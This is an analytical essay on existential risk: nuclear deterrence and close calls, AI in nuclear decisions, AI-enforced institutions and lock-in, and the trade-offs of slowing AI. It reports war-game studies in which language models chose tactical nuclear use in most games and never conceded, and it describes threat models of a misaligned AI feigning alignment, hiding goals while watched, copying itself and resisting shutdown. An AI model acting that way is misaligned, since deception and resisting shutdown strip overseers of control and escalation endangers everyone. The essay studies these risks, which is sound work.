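A made-up example shows how much the existential risk depends on humanity's chance of recovery. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, half of such wars involve the largest arsenals, and one in five of those causes a severe global famine. If humanity failed to recover from one such famine in a hundred, the existential risk would be about 0.1 percent a century, the same as Ord's estimate. If it failed to recover from one in ten, the risk would be about 1 percent a century. Of these numbers, the 77 years without nuclear war are evidence only about the yearly chance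 of war.

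## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, and whether that can last

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. If this is because governments have learned to control the weapons, the danger should stay low for as long as the controls last, and people could try similar controls on other technologies. If it is mostly luck, the past eight decades give no assurance that the weapons will stay unused.

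### Fear of retaliation

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case that nuclear weapons themselves keep the peace. *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) calls them "a tremendous force for peace". Governments often start conventional wars because they think they can win with bearable losses, and they are often wrong. That mistake is much harder to make when even a few warheads fired in return would do more damage than any victory is worth. Waltz had already concluded in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons is better than no spread. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists his main claims, including that the weapons make governments cautious, especially weak ones.

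South Asia gives Waltz some support. India and Pakistan fought three wars before they both had nuclear weapons, and only much smaller ones since. But even the smaller ones can be risky. In their latest conflict, in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation, which Waltz would stress. His critics would point to the choice of targets, because a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them quickly.

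Fear of retaliation also leaves much unexplained. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply. The United States fought North Vietnam for years and lost without using its nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had none.

### A norm against use

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argued that American leaders held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they had come to see them as unlike any others. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained that people drew a false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, and he wanted to break it down. His complaint is good evidence for a norm, because he disliked the norm and still had to take it into account. By the 1991 war against Iraq, American leaders hardly considered nuclear use. In *How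 Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (2018), Tannenwald traces the taboo to a powerful revulsion at weapons this destructive.

Leaders had practical reasons for restraint too. Nuclear weapons were poorly suited to fighting guerrillas in a jungle, and using them would have angered allies and encouraged other countries to build their own. The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans, whose answers depended largely on whether the weapons would be militarily useful. People answering a survey don't bear a president's responsibility, so a taboo could still be strong among leaders. But if public revulsion is this weak, the norm probably depends on conventional weapons remaining good enough to achieve military goals.

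Fear of retaliation should still deter nuclear rivals from using nuclear weapons on each other even after somebody has used one elsewhere. The taboo against nuclear use might be less durable, because a single use that brought a quick victory and little punishment could do it lasting damage.

### Organisations under stress

Fear and revulsion influence leaders who are deciding whether to attack, but they do much less to prevent a launch caused by a mistake. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and events move too fast for anyone to understand them. Extra safety devices can make things worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

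The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases took place on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin made the wrong alarm ring there, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. They knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

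Waltz and Scott Sagan argued about this for years, most fully in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Scott Sagan mainly argues there that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. A 2026 article, *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, adds that one leader holds most of the power in many of these states, and that institutions do less to check that leader's overconfidence and other biases. Waltz could be right about what governments want and Scott Sagan about what their organisations sometimes do. Deliberate nuclear attacks would then be very rare, and most of the remaining risk would come from accidents, false alarms and crises that get out of control.

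### Three close calls

On 27 October 1962, American warships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow, the heat on board was extreme, and some of the officers thought war had started. According to Nautilus, two of the three senior officers wanted to fire the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Most of this comes from the recollections of one crew member, and other veterans doubt that the submarine came so close to firing.

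If the account is right, the safeguard that worked was the need for senior officers to agree. But Arkhipov was on board because he was chief of staff of the submarine group. On most of the other submarines, the captain would have needed only the political officer's consent, and there was no lock controlled from Moscow to stop them.

The outcome of a false alarm in November 1979 depended much less on one person. Screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack, found nothing, and judged the alarm false within minutes, though some fighter planes had already taken off. Because the independent sensors worked as intended, almost any competent crew would probably have reached the same conclusion.

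On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer at a Soviet warning centre reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system, which had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust. Ground radars could not provide an independent check until several minutes later, so what Soviet commanders heard in the meantime depended on Petrov's judgement. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for the radars, so war would not necessarily have followed.

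Former secretary of state Dean Acheson attributed the outcome of the Cuban crisis to "plain dumb luck". Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people who overlook luck become too confident that they can control nuclear crises, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. The argument is strongest for B-59 and weakest for 1979. How much luck mattered in Petrov's case depends on what other officers would have done in his place, which nobody knows. If nine in ten would have made the same call, his service had trained or selected its officers well, but if only half would have, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty.

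### Whether the danger fell, and what happened next

Governments improved the system after 1962. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his final offer over the radio to save time. The two countries set up a direct hotline the next year. The United States also began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with a code from higher command. These locks protect against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a president who gives the right code because of a false alarm.

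Arms control treaties banned most nuclear tests in 1963, committed most of the world to staying non-nuclear from 1968, and limited American and Soviet missiles from 1972. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and, by SIPRI's estimate, 12,187 in January 2026. This reduction probably did more to limit the damage from a war than to make one less likely. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads remain on high alert, and a false alarm could still lead to their launch.

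The years without nuclear war can't show whether the danger fell. The table gives three hypothetical paths with the same cumulative risk since 1949. The yearly risk halves every 20 years on one path and doubles every 20 years on another.

| Path | Yearly risk in 1949 | Yearly risk in 2026 | Chance of no war in those 77 years | Chance of none in the next 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1.4% | 0.1% | 68% | 98% |
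| Steady | 0.5% | 0.5% | 68% | 88% |
| Rising | 0.1% | 1.4% | 68% | 57% |

Evidence that the danger of nuclear war fell therefore has to come from the safeguards and from relations between the rivals. Judging by these, the danger probably fell between the early 1960s and the 1990s, though it rose for a time in the early 1980s. The same kind of evidence now suggests that the danger is rising.

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered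 to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the same sentence in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

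The end of New START also ended the treaty's declarations, which had been a source of official figures on Russian and American deployments (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Without such figures, each side is more likely to plan for the worst.

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though it still has only about 620 warheads, compared with roughly 4,400 usable ones in Russia. How it stores them may matter more than how many it has. China has traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles, which rules out a hasty launch, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have up to 34 deployed. It is also developing an early-warning system, and if it comes to rely on launching before incoming missiles land, it will face the same problem of false alarms as Russia and the United States.

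In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight, which stands for global catastrophe (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The clock's setting expresses a panel's judgement about several dangers together and is not a probability. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

### Whether great powers fight less than they used to

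Because a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a crisis or a conventional war, a lasting decline in great-power war would also reduce the nuclear danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that such a decline has occurred, partly because of trade, democracy and changing attitudes to violence. He attributes little of it to nuclear weapons. If he is right, the peace has several causes and could survive the loss of one.

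In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed the claim that war has declined. He measured how often states used force against each other, adjusting for how many were in a position to fight, and found no general decline over two centuries, only a drop after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large once they began. This second finding is more worrying for anyone relying on wars to stay limited.

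In a 2018 paper, the statistician Aaron Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out from past fluctuations in war. Until then, luck could explain it, as in his simulated histories in the previous section.

Clauset's result leaves open the possibility that something changed in 1945, because very large wars are so rare that even a real improvement would take generations to show up in the data. Pinker can reasonably point to the causes he proposes for the decline in war as well as to the number of wars, but several of those causes have weakened. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, writes that governments increasingly use trade, energy and technology as weapons, although people once expected interdependence to keep the peace.

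### AI in nuclear decisions

Nuclear-armed states are beginning to use AI in and around their command systems. Kristensen and Korda say this AI is generally assumed to do supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring. Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make or recommend the decisions themselves.

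In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was accidental.

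Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent back off only a quarter of the time.

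These results are alarming, but they come from simulations in which no one could die, and the models may just have been playing to win. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. The questions were based on 151 scenarios by experts in international relations, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but only 1.9 percent of the time.

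The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the answer choices, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. An officer who asked for advice twice could easily get two different recommendations. The contrast with Payne's results suggests that a model's answer to a single calm question is a poor predictor of what it would do in a long crisis with a deadline.

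No government is known to let AI decide on a launch, so the more immediate concern is how AI affects the people who do decide. The Irregular Warfare Center uses Petrov's case to argue that military AI is shortening the time between detecting an attack and responding to it, and that its confident, opaque outputs leave less room for human doubt. AI could also help, because software that compared satellite and radar data well might have recognised the reflected sunlight that caused Petrov's false alarm. A faster and more accurate warning system makes accidental war less likely if leaders use the time it saves to check the warning, but could make it more likely if they use that time to launch sooner.

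Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States said so jointly in November 2024, but as the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* observes, they did not define what human control means in practice. The paper suggests that leaders need to know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. By that standard, a president with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would have only formal control.

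In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

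Governments may also be tempted to automate their nuclear threats on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make these threats more effective. An enemy may hope that a human leader will lose their nerve, but has less reason to expect an automatic system to back down. A country that automated its threats would also give up the hesitation that Arkhipov and Petrov showed.

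### What other technologies can borrow

Some nuclear safeguards would be useful for almost any dangerous technology. Independent sensors showed that the 1979 alarm was false. Similarly, a laboratory or an AI company can have a second team check a dangerous result using separate data. Requiring several people to approve an irreversible step takes little effort. Rival governments can set up direct lines of communication before they need them.

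Nuclear weapons were easier to contain because few actors could produce the materials, which are hard to make. Seismographs can detect an underground test on the other side of the world, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Governments could sign treaties with rivals they didn't trust because they could check many of the promises themselves.

Biological weapons show what can happen when those checks are missing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued for over a decade about whether to believe it.

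AI falls somewhere in between. Training the most capable models takes scarce chips and large data centres, which outsiders can find and count. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and satellites can't show what a data centre is computing or whether a human is in charge of a command system. Private companies do most of the work and expect to earn enormous sums from it, which was never true of warheads.

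Deterrence transfers even less well to other technologies. It works only if others can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A government that released a pathogen might hope nobody could trace it, and the few people who would destroy civilization even if it killed them would not fear retaliation. The threat of retaliation also can't prevent a laboratory accident or make an AI system do what its developers intended.

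The nuclear powers also had time to learn from their mistakes. They set up the hotline only after the Cuban crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled, and they could do so because the crisis had ended peacefully. If a technology's first serious failure might be permanent, people would have to put safeguards in place without such experience.

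## Whether institutions backed by advanced AI could keep risk low for thousands of years

The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years and New START for 15. Lasting safety would need arrangements that hold for thousands of years, and no government has lasted nearly that long without a break. Some researchers think advanced AI could make such arrangements possible. AI could also make a tyranny permanent, or cause a catastrophe before anyone has built an institution to prevent it.

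### How reliable the arrangements would have to be

For a 90 percent chance of getting through the next 10,000 years without an existential catastrophe, the cumulative hazard over the whole period can be at most 0.105, since exp(−0.105) is about 0.9. Spread evenly, that is about one in 95,000 a year, or roughly 0.1 percent a century.

This allowance has to cover every danger at once, so five independent dangers of equal size could each contribute only about one in 475,000 a year. By the 95 percent standard used earlier for nuclear war, ruling out a total risk above one in 95,000 a year by observation alone would take about 284,000 years without a catastrophe.

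### How long states have lasted

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. This method measures what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards, which gives a hazard rate for each age. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end also rose steeply at first, but it levelled off after about two centuries.

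The 324 states in the study lasted about 200 years on average, the figure in the title of Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). That corresponds to an average hazard of 0.5 percent a year, about 475 times the allowance for 10,000 years of safety. Lifespans varied widely. In an interview carried by NZCity, Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, contrasts the Byzantine Empire's 1,000 years with the 15 years of China's Qin dynasty. Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average, which is a discouraging sign for world government.

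Because the risk levels off, a few states can last far longer than the average, but this is not evidence that institutions become safer with age. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes an earlier study of 42 empires, which found that the risk was the same at every age. Under either finding, a state that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to survive the next century than one that has lasted three hundred.

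Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may weaken because of growing inequality, environmental damage, increasing complexity, or institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the example of the Pueblo farming societies of the American Southwest, which went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. An institution that remembered its rules perfectly could still weaken for any of these reasons.

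The lifespans of past states are only a rough guide to how long institutions could keep risk low. In Kemp's dataset, the "end" of a state can mean a total collapse, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a new dynasty in China. Many dates are approximate. Kemp left out city-states and 30 other polities whose dates or status as states were unclear, including the Papal States, which lasted more than a thousand years. The study also leaves out recent states, partly because they still exist and partly because modern politics works differently. Scheffer still doubts that modern societies are immune to whatever weakened the old ones, according to the University of Exeter.

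A more basic difference is that civilization usually survives the end of a state. Suppose the world's safeguards depended on a government that lasted 200 years on average, and that each change of government carried some chance of existential catastrophe. To keep the risk within one in 95,000 a year, that chance would have to be below about one in 475. If it were 5 percent, governments would have to last about 4,700 years. People could therefore meet the target by making institutions last longer or by making their failure less dangerous.

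### Why AI might make institutions last

Governments end mostly because founders die, their successors want something else, soldiers change sides, or rivals invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would make it possible to remove nearly all of these causes. The result would be lock-in, meaning institutions or values so stable that they may last indefinitely. They do not claim that anyone will do this.

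The institution first has to keep its goals unchanged. A computer can store several copies of a file, compare them, and repair any that differ. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1 percent chance of loss every year, and replaces the lost ones at the end of each year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in any given year is one in 10^20.

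People can read the same constitution in opposite ways, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest preserving minds as well as a written text. AI systems that understood the founders' intentions, or even digital emulations of the founders' brains, could work out what the institution's goals imply in a situation nobody had foreseen.

Someone also has to act on the goals. Human officials grow old, and each generation has to train and trust the next. An AI official could run from the same stored copy in the year 5000 as in the year 2100. If its behaviour drifted, other systems could detect the change and restore the original. It would not get tired, and a government could run as many copies as it had computers for.

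Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

The part about storage is convincing, but the rest depends on people being able to give an AI the goals they intend. Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. The copies would share the weakness that Amodei sees in today's AI systems, since an input that fooled one copy would fool all of them. If each year carried a one in 10,000 chance that somebody would find such an input and use it to cause an existential catastrophe, the hazard would be more than nine times the allowance, however many copies were running.

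One advantage of AI over premodern states is that people can test it in bulk. Instead of waiting 284,000 years, engineers could run 284,000 copies through one simulated year each. The results would be useful evidence, but only about the kinds of crisis the engineers had thought to simulate. A system with hidden goals might also behave well only while it was being watched.

### A single power at the top

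The most durable institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would be a form of what Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, its two main powers are the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and the ability to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation.

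A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. It could contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine could act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

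The attraction is that a singleton can solve coordination problems that independent states may never solve, including the arms races that worried Shulman.

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. A singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but only one that was already good would choose to do so.

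Someone can rationally want a singleton eventually and still oppose creating one soon. Suppose a divided world faces a 1 percent existential risk every century, while a singleton would remove that risk but has a 20 percent chance of being permanently bad. Over 10,000 years the divided world has a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, so creating a singleton looks better than staying divided. But if a century of preparation would cut the chance of a bad singleton to 15 percent, waiting that century would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 84 percent. If the divided world's risk were 10 percent a century, the same wait would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 76.5 percent.

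### AI as a defender between rivals

AI could also make people safer without putting anyone in charge of the world. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes tools that would help independent governments see dangers coming and keep their promises to each other.

AI could help people foresee dangerous inventions, and two rivals who both trusted its forecasting record might at least agree on what was likely to happen. Negotiators often have to hide information that would reveal a possible deal. An AI go-between could examine both sides' secrets and disclose only the agreement.

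The most valuable use of advanced AI may be checking that countries comply with treaties. Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors could pass on what they learn. An AI inspector could check for forbidden weapons, report only whether it had found any, and erase everything else. If it were reliable enough, governments might also let it enforce some of a treaty's terms. Other AI tools could screen DNA orders for dangerous viruses or spot an outbreak early enough to contain it.

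Forethought thinks extra work could bring some of these tools forward by months or even years, but others by only a few weeks. It also notes that a group can usually speed up a helpful tool on its own, while delaying a harmful one tends to require wide agreement.

Compared with a singleton, this approach leaves more ways to correct a mistake but gives much weaker guarantees. An inspector can catch a government that breaks a treaty but can't stop one from withdrawing, as the United States did from the INF Treaty. Forethought warns that the tools could also help a small group take and keep power, and that binding commitments could tempt governments to extort each other.

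### Getting through the years before safety

Even if AI could eventually keep the world safe, the period when it arrives might be the most dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill helped write, argues that people can't just align AI and leave everything else to it, because some dangers would come before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead.

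The forecast of rapid change is based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Forethought estimated that the total research effort of AI systems would grow at least 25-fold a year around the time it caught up with the human total. The world's research effort would then grow far faster than it ever has, and a century's worth of invention could arrive in less than ten years.

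Some things would speed up more than others. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help leaders think faster, but legislatures and elections would still follow their usual schedules.

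New weapons could arrive in the same few years. A large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. An economy run by robots could build far larger nuclear arsenals than today's. An effective missile defence would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, and rivals who expected it to be built might strike first. Forethought expects the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher "for many years".

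Relatively few such years would be enough to miss the target. Ten years with an existential risk of 1 percent a year would use up 95 percent of the risk allowed over the next 10,000 years. Most global catastrophes would not be existential, so the yearly existential risk could be much lower than the risk Forethought has in mind, but it would have to be far lower to meet the target.

If several countries built powerful AI at about the same time, each might become very stable at home while remaining dangerous to the others. Five such countries would form ten pairs, so keeping the total existential risk from wars between them below one in 95,000 a year would require an average risk per pair below about one in 950,000. AI-run inspections would help, but nobody has experience of rivals keeping the peace that reliably.

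The most serious case is an AI that nobody controls. Forethought points out that a misaligned system might pretend to share its developers' goals until it had made many copies of itself and could resist shutdown. The same features that would make a well-aligned institution last (backups, tireless enforcement and no need for a successor) would then protect the AI's rule from people.

There are reasons for hope, some of which come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself. The same burst of invention could bring clean indoor air, protective equipment and much better ways to verify treaties. Richer people also tend to spend more on safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models. Whether these defences would come soon enough depends on what people choose to build first, since the forecast doesn't imply that defences will automatically come before threats.

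MacAskill's later work focuses on what might become permanent during this period. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in quality, will fall by about a third this century. Events in the next few decades would therefore settle a good part of how well the future goes. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several of these causes, including institutions enforced by AGI, global concentration of power and the settlement of space. MacAskill is not confident that any of these will happen, and the estimate of a third is a personal judgement that nobody can check.

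### Safe because nobody can change it

The stable situation that Shulman expects the world to reach could be a permanent tyranny. Even a government that wasn't cruel and prevented every war and plague would be an existential catastrophe if it was badly mistaken about what makes life worth living and nobody could ever replace it.

Oppressive governments have always depended on soldiers who will shoot and officials who will obey, and these people can desert or change sides. Forethought argues that an automated army and police force would remove this check. AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised, and machines could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died.

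Such a regime would not need all of these tools at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the process by which a short period of entrenched power gives rulers time to arrange a longer one. Falling risk is therefore good only if the society that survives is worth preserving. A regime with a 20 percent chance of falling in its first decade, halving every decade after that, would have a 65 percent chance of lasting forever, the same as a civilization whose risk halves each century.

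Even well-meaning founders could do terrible harm this way. If a world government had made the values of most rulers in 1700 permanent, slavery might still be legal everywhere. People today have no strong reason to think they are the first generation without a comparable blind spot.

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill's earlier writing uses one name for different things. The most important distinction for safety is between fixing everyone's values and fixing a few prohibitions. A permanent ban on making plague weapons would rule out very little that anybody could reasonably want. Almost any lasting safety requires some narrow, permanent prohibitions like this, so an objection to all lock-in would also be an objection to almost any lasting safety.

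Keeping the enforcer's role narrow would be difficult, because an enforcer strong enough to stop every government on Earth from building a weapon is probably also strong enough to stop them from replacing the enforcer. If its founders allow amendments, those add risk too. Suppose people revise the safety rules once a decade, and each revision has a one in 1,000 chance of removing a safeguard and causing an existential catastrophe. The revisions alone would add a risk of one in 10,000 a year, again more than nine times the allowance.

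### Safety that leaves room for change

Several proposals try to avoid a permanent ruler. Bostrom's subtle enforcer would handle security and leave other choices open. Treaties that AI helps to verify would let governments stay independent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, and giving many groups access to the best AI, so that nobody can seize lasting control. Defensive technology like that on Shulman's list would protect people no matter who governs them.

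| Proposal | What people could still change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal enforcer | Everything except the basic security rules | If it goes wrong, nobody outside can correct it |
| Treaties verified by AI | Any term, if the parties agree | A government can leave |
| Control of AI spread among many countries | Almost everything | Rivals may still race or fight |
| Defensive technology | Everything | It does little against hostile AI or a deliberate nuclear attack |

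Spreading control helps prevent tyranny but makes it harder to stop a reckless country or company, while a strong enforcer has the opposite trade-off. The better choice depends on whether rivalry or tyranny is the larger danger, and nobody has good estimates of either over thousands of years.

MacAskill's "viatopia" is a society that may not be ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future. Like Ord's Long Reflection, it makes sense only if people are safe enough to take their time. If the risk of destruction were 0.1 percent a century, a civilization would have about a 1 percent chance of being destroyed during a thousand years of reflection. At 20 percent a century, the chance would be almost 90 percent.

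Unlike the other proposals, defensive technology would keep working when governments fail. If defences were so good that only one change of government in 500 led to an existential catastrophe, institutions that lasted 200 years, as premodern states did, would give humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000 years.

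## When slowing AI lowers total risk and when it raises it

Any plan that relies on advanced AI to keep the world safe requires people to build that AI without losing control of it. Going slower by itself adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, but it also gives safety researchers more time, which can lower both. Delay lowers total risk if the research removes more risk than the extra months add.

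### A worked example

Suppose development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386. Suppose also that half of this cumulative risk, 0.693, is state risk and half is transition risk.

If developers go at half speed and researchers learn nothing from the extra time, the state risk doubles to 1.386 and the transition risk stays at 0.693. The total is 2.079, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent. If researchers use the extra time to halve every hazard, the total is 1.040 and the chance falls to about 65 percent. Slowing down lowers total risk only if research cuts the hazards by more than a third, since two-thirds of 2.079 is 1.386, the total at full speed.

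The size of the cut needed depends on how much of the danger is state risk:

| Share of full-speed risk that is state risk | Half speed, no safety gain | Half speed, every hazard halved | Cut in hazards needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | None |
| A tenth | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| Half | 87.5% | 65% | 33% |
| All | 94% | 75% | 50% |

Whether slowing AI lowers total risk does not depend on how high the risk is at full speed. If full speed carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, split evenly between the two kinds of risk, half speed would raise that chance to 14.6 percent with no improvement in safety, but lower it to 7.6 percent if research halved every hazard. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is overall could therefore still agree about whether to slow down.

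### Dangers outside AI

While people wait for safer AI, they still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that more advanced AI might help prevent. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to about 7 percent a century, or a little under 0.1 percent a year. At 0.1 percent a year, ten years of delay would add about one percentage point of risk.

That is a small loss if AI is very dangerous. In the example above, reducing the risk from 75 to 65 percent would be well worth a ten-year delay even if the outside risk were 1 percent a year. But suppose the risk from AI were only 5 percent and ten years of research would halve it. The delay would then raise the total chance of survival from 95 to 96.5 percent if the outside risk were 0.1 percent a year, but lower it to 88 percent if the outside risk were 1 percent a year.

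Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a simple model of this choice from 2021. It is worth waiting another year as long as the year's safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the outside dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. If the outside hazard is a constant h a year and the risk from launching AI falls at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

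h/(h + r)

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 75 percent and falls by a tenth every year. With an outside risk of 0.1 percent a year, people should wait about 42 years, until the risk from AI is 0.9 percent. With an outside risk of 1 percent a year, they should wait about 20 years and accept a 9 percent risk from AI. This calculation treats all the risk from AI as transition risk, so it leaves out the danger from AI systems already in use during the wait.

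### When a pause does the most good

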